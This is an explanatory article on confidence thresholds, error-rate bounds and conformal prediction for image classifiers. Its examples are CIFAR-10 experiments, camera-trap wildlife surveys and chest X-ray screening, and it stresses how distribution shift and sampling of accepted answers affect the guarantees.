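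With a 5% error target and 1,000 labelled images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 images, of which 15 were misclassified. The observed error rate was therefore 1.8%, with an upper limit of 4.03%. The limit would have been about 2.7% for a single threshold chosen in advance, so much of the gap between the observed rate and the limit comes from comparing 315 rules. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the same threshold accepted 84.82%, with an error rate of 2.05%.

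The table shows the share of test images accepted at the 5% target. "None" means that no threshold met the target, so the system would have referred every image.

| Score | AUROC | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | Test error with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% | 2.05% |
| MSP, entropy and feature distance | 0.8814 | none | 67.67% | 80.61% | 2.21% |
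| Feature distance | 0.8224 | none | none | 61.96% | 1.65% |

A worse ranking does the most harm when labels are scarce. Even with no errors, a threshold must accept at least 171 labelled images before the upper limit on its error rate falls to 5%. With 250 labels, the entropy threshold accepted 178 images with no errors and just qualified. Any score that placed one confident mistake among those images would fail. An operator who had chosen one score and one sample size in advance would have only 21 rules to compare and would need 118 accepted images without an error.

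Gogulapati trained one network once, on one dataset. The tiny difference in AUROC between MSP and entropy could be due to the choice of test images, and another training run could change the other results. The guarantee covers only the average over all accepted answers. The classifier mistook cats for dogs or dogs for cats in 133 of its 708 errors, so an accepted "cat" may be wrong more often than an accepted "truck".

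### Why the guarantee lapses when images change

The binomial formula assumes that the labelled images and the future ones are independent draws from the same source. Suppose accepted answers are wrong 1% of the time on clear photographs and 20% of the time on foggy ones. If 5% of the accepted photographs are foggy, the overall error rate is about 2%. If a wet autumn raises that share to 30%, the error rate rises to 6.7%, even though the classifier and the threshold haven't changed. Labelling more photographs from before the autumn wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the old error rate.

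Gogulapati did not test ShiftGuard on changed images. An operator who expects the images to change has to label new ones regularly, including a random sample of those accepted, and recompute the threshold.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of accepting or withholding one answer. In its simplest form, it uses softmax outputs as follows:

1. For each of 99 labelled images, compute one minus the probability given to the true class.
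2. For a 90% guarantee, take the 90th smallest of these values. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new image, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20.

For the photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the set contains cat and dog. If the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time on average, even when the softmax probabilities are badly calibrated.

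An operator might accept an answer automatically when the prediction set contains only one class, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those answers separately. If 60% of the images have one-class sets, and the 10% whose sets miss the correct class are all among them, one in six accepted answers is wrong.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues criticize conformal methods that rely on softmax outputs alone. When a classifier is confidently wrong, these methods can produce a small prediction set that omits the true class, which wrongly suggests that the image was easy to classify. They adjust the calculation with the energy score, so that images with small logits get larger sets.

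They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a method that adds classes in order of probability until their total passes a threshold. With a 95% guarantee, the average set shrank from 6.91 classes to 6.49. With a 90% guarantee, it hardly changed, from 3.17 to 3.16. The sets contained the true class about as often as before, so the remedy affects only how informative they are.

### Wildlife surveys

Camera traps are unattended cameras that photograph passing animals, and a single survey can produce millions of images. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies of automated analysis of such images. Only 70 of the studies reported a field trial or routine use, while 124 tested a system beyond its training data. The measured losses in performance in those tests ranged from about six points to nearly seventy.

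*Innovations in Camera Trapping Technology and Approaches* describes an early result from Norouzzadeh and colleagues, whose network could label 99.3% of the Snapshot Serengeti images automatically while matching the volunteers' accuracy of 96.6%. The 3.4% error rate among accepted answers is impressive, but it applies to one project's archive, not to new places.

*A semi-automatic workflow to process images from small mammal camera traps* (Böhner, Kleiven and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which ecologists check a sample of the automatic labels, retrain the network if necessary and correct doubtful labels by hand. COAT, a Norwegian programme that monitors the Arctic tundra, uses this process routinely and has extended it to mountain regions across Norway.

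Alsini reports figures for what appears to be the same system, which accepts labels with a confidence above 0.9. Accuracy fell from 98.2% on the original validation images to 82.1% in two new areas. Retraining on 3,276 of more than 400,000 new images raised accuracy to 94.8%, and the share of labels above that threshold rose from 73.7% to 94.9%.

The review gives no error rate for the accepted labels. If the accuracy and the share describe the same images, that rate could have been from 0 to 24% before retraining and is at most 5.5% after it. The larger share of confident labels saves work but isn't evidence of safety, since a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

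Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, did check the accepted answers. The photographs came from an existing deer survey on an island off Tasmania. Three people spent about two weeks reviewing seven weeks of photographs for wallabies and their smaller relatives, pademelons. The confidence score was the average of the scores from two object detectors, not a softmax maximum. For each camera and week, the automatic system recorded the animals as present, with no human review, if at least one detection passed the threshold. The table compares these records with the manual ones.

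| Threshold | Wrongly recorded as present | Missed | Estimated number of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 172 | 5 of 162 | 241 |
| 0.5 | 8 of 152 | 18 of 162 | 181 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 142 | 24 of 162 | 148 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 138 | 27 of 162 | 117 |
| Manual review | | | 142 |

With a threshold of 0.75, about 3% of the accepted records were wrong and the population estimate was close to the manual one. But raising the threshold by 0.05 lowered the estimate by 31 animals, so the close match may be partly luck. The test also covered only one survey area, and the researchers chose the best threshold using the same manual records they used to evaluate it.

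Thresholds tuned on one set of images do not necessarily help on another. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a classifier for British wildlife with thresholds tuned on 4,626 validation images. On images from outside the training data, accuracy was 88.9% with these thresholds and 88.8% with the defaults. The average share of each species' images that the classifier found fell from 86.6% to 81.3%.

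The same confidence can also correspond to different error rates in different networks. Another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, a camera-trap study (Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues, 2023), trained five networks on the same European images and tested them in three new areas. In a Portuguese national park, the expected calibration error ranged from 2.4% for the best network to 34.3% for a small one designed to run inside cameras. A threshold of 0.9 copied from one network to another could therefore let through many more errors.

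Other records in Alsini's review show how much depends on the task:

- A system that watched curlew nests sent alerts when confidence exceeded 0.30. In six weeks of live use at 11 nesting sites, every alert for an adult curlew was right.
- On lake photographs, a general animal detector found 55% of the birds at a threshold of 0.1, but only 2.5% of its detections were right. At 0.8 it found 9% of the birds. The researchers gave up on automation and checked all 142,801 images by hand.
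- In a survey of three desert species, fully automatic labels gave estimates of how much of the area each species occupied that were off by between −33% and +166%. Using the classifier only to remove empty images saved 97.7% of the labour and matched the results of double manual review.

Fully automatic labels are sometimes good enough. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) reports that, for most mammals at three study sites, maps of where species live were very similar whether the labels came from AI or from experts. The summary gives no threshold or error rate, and similar maps don't show that individual labels were right.

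Reviewers can check accepted answers by looking at a sample of them. *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI* describes a survey with about 3.5 million images, nearly all of which the model predicted to be empty. The researchers reviewed at least 100 of these "empty" images from each camera placement where possible. If none of 100 images contains an animal, the binomial formula gives an upper limit of 3%, at 95% confidence, for the share of "empty" images that do. Among 20,000 such images from one camera, the model could therefore still have missed about 600 photographs of animals, so rare species need larger samples.

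### Medical images

In medicine, a system can have a low error rate among accepted answers and still miss a large share of disease cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, and a system accepts 800 of the 1,000 as normal with an error rate of 1%. It has then missed eight pneumonia cases, or 40% of the total. A hospital therefore needs a separate limit on missed cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of missed cases and false alarms to later work.

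A confidence threshold may also do little to prevent errors at a new site. In the chest X-ray experiments by Chapagai and colleagues, 42% of the more confident findings in Hanoi were still false alarms. That study and the one by Zhang, Lam and colleagues used archived images, so neither measured how often a system in routine care was wrong about the images it accepted.

To measure that rate, a hospital would have to send a random sample of accepted images to a doctor as well. It would need about 3,000 such checks without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted "normal" images is wrong.
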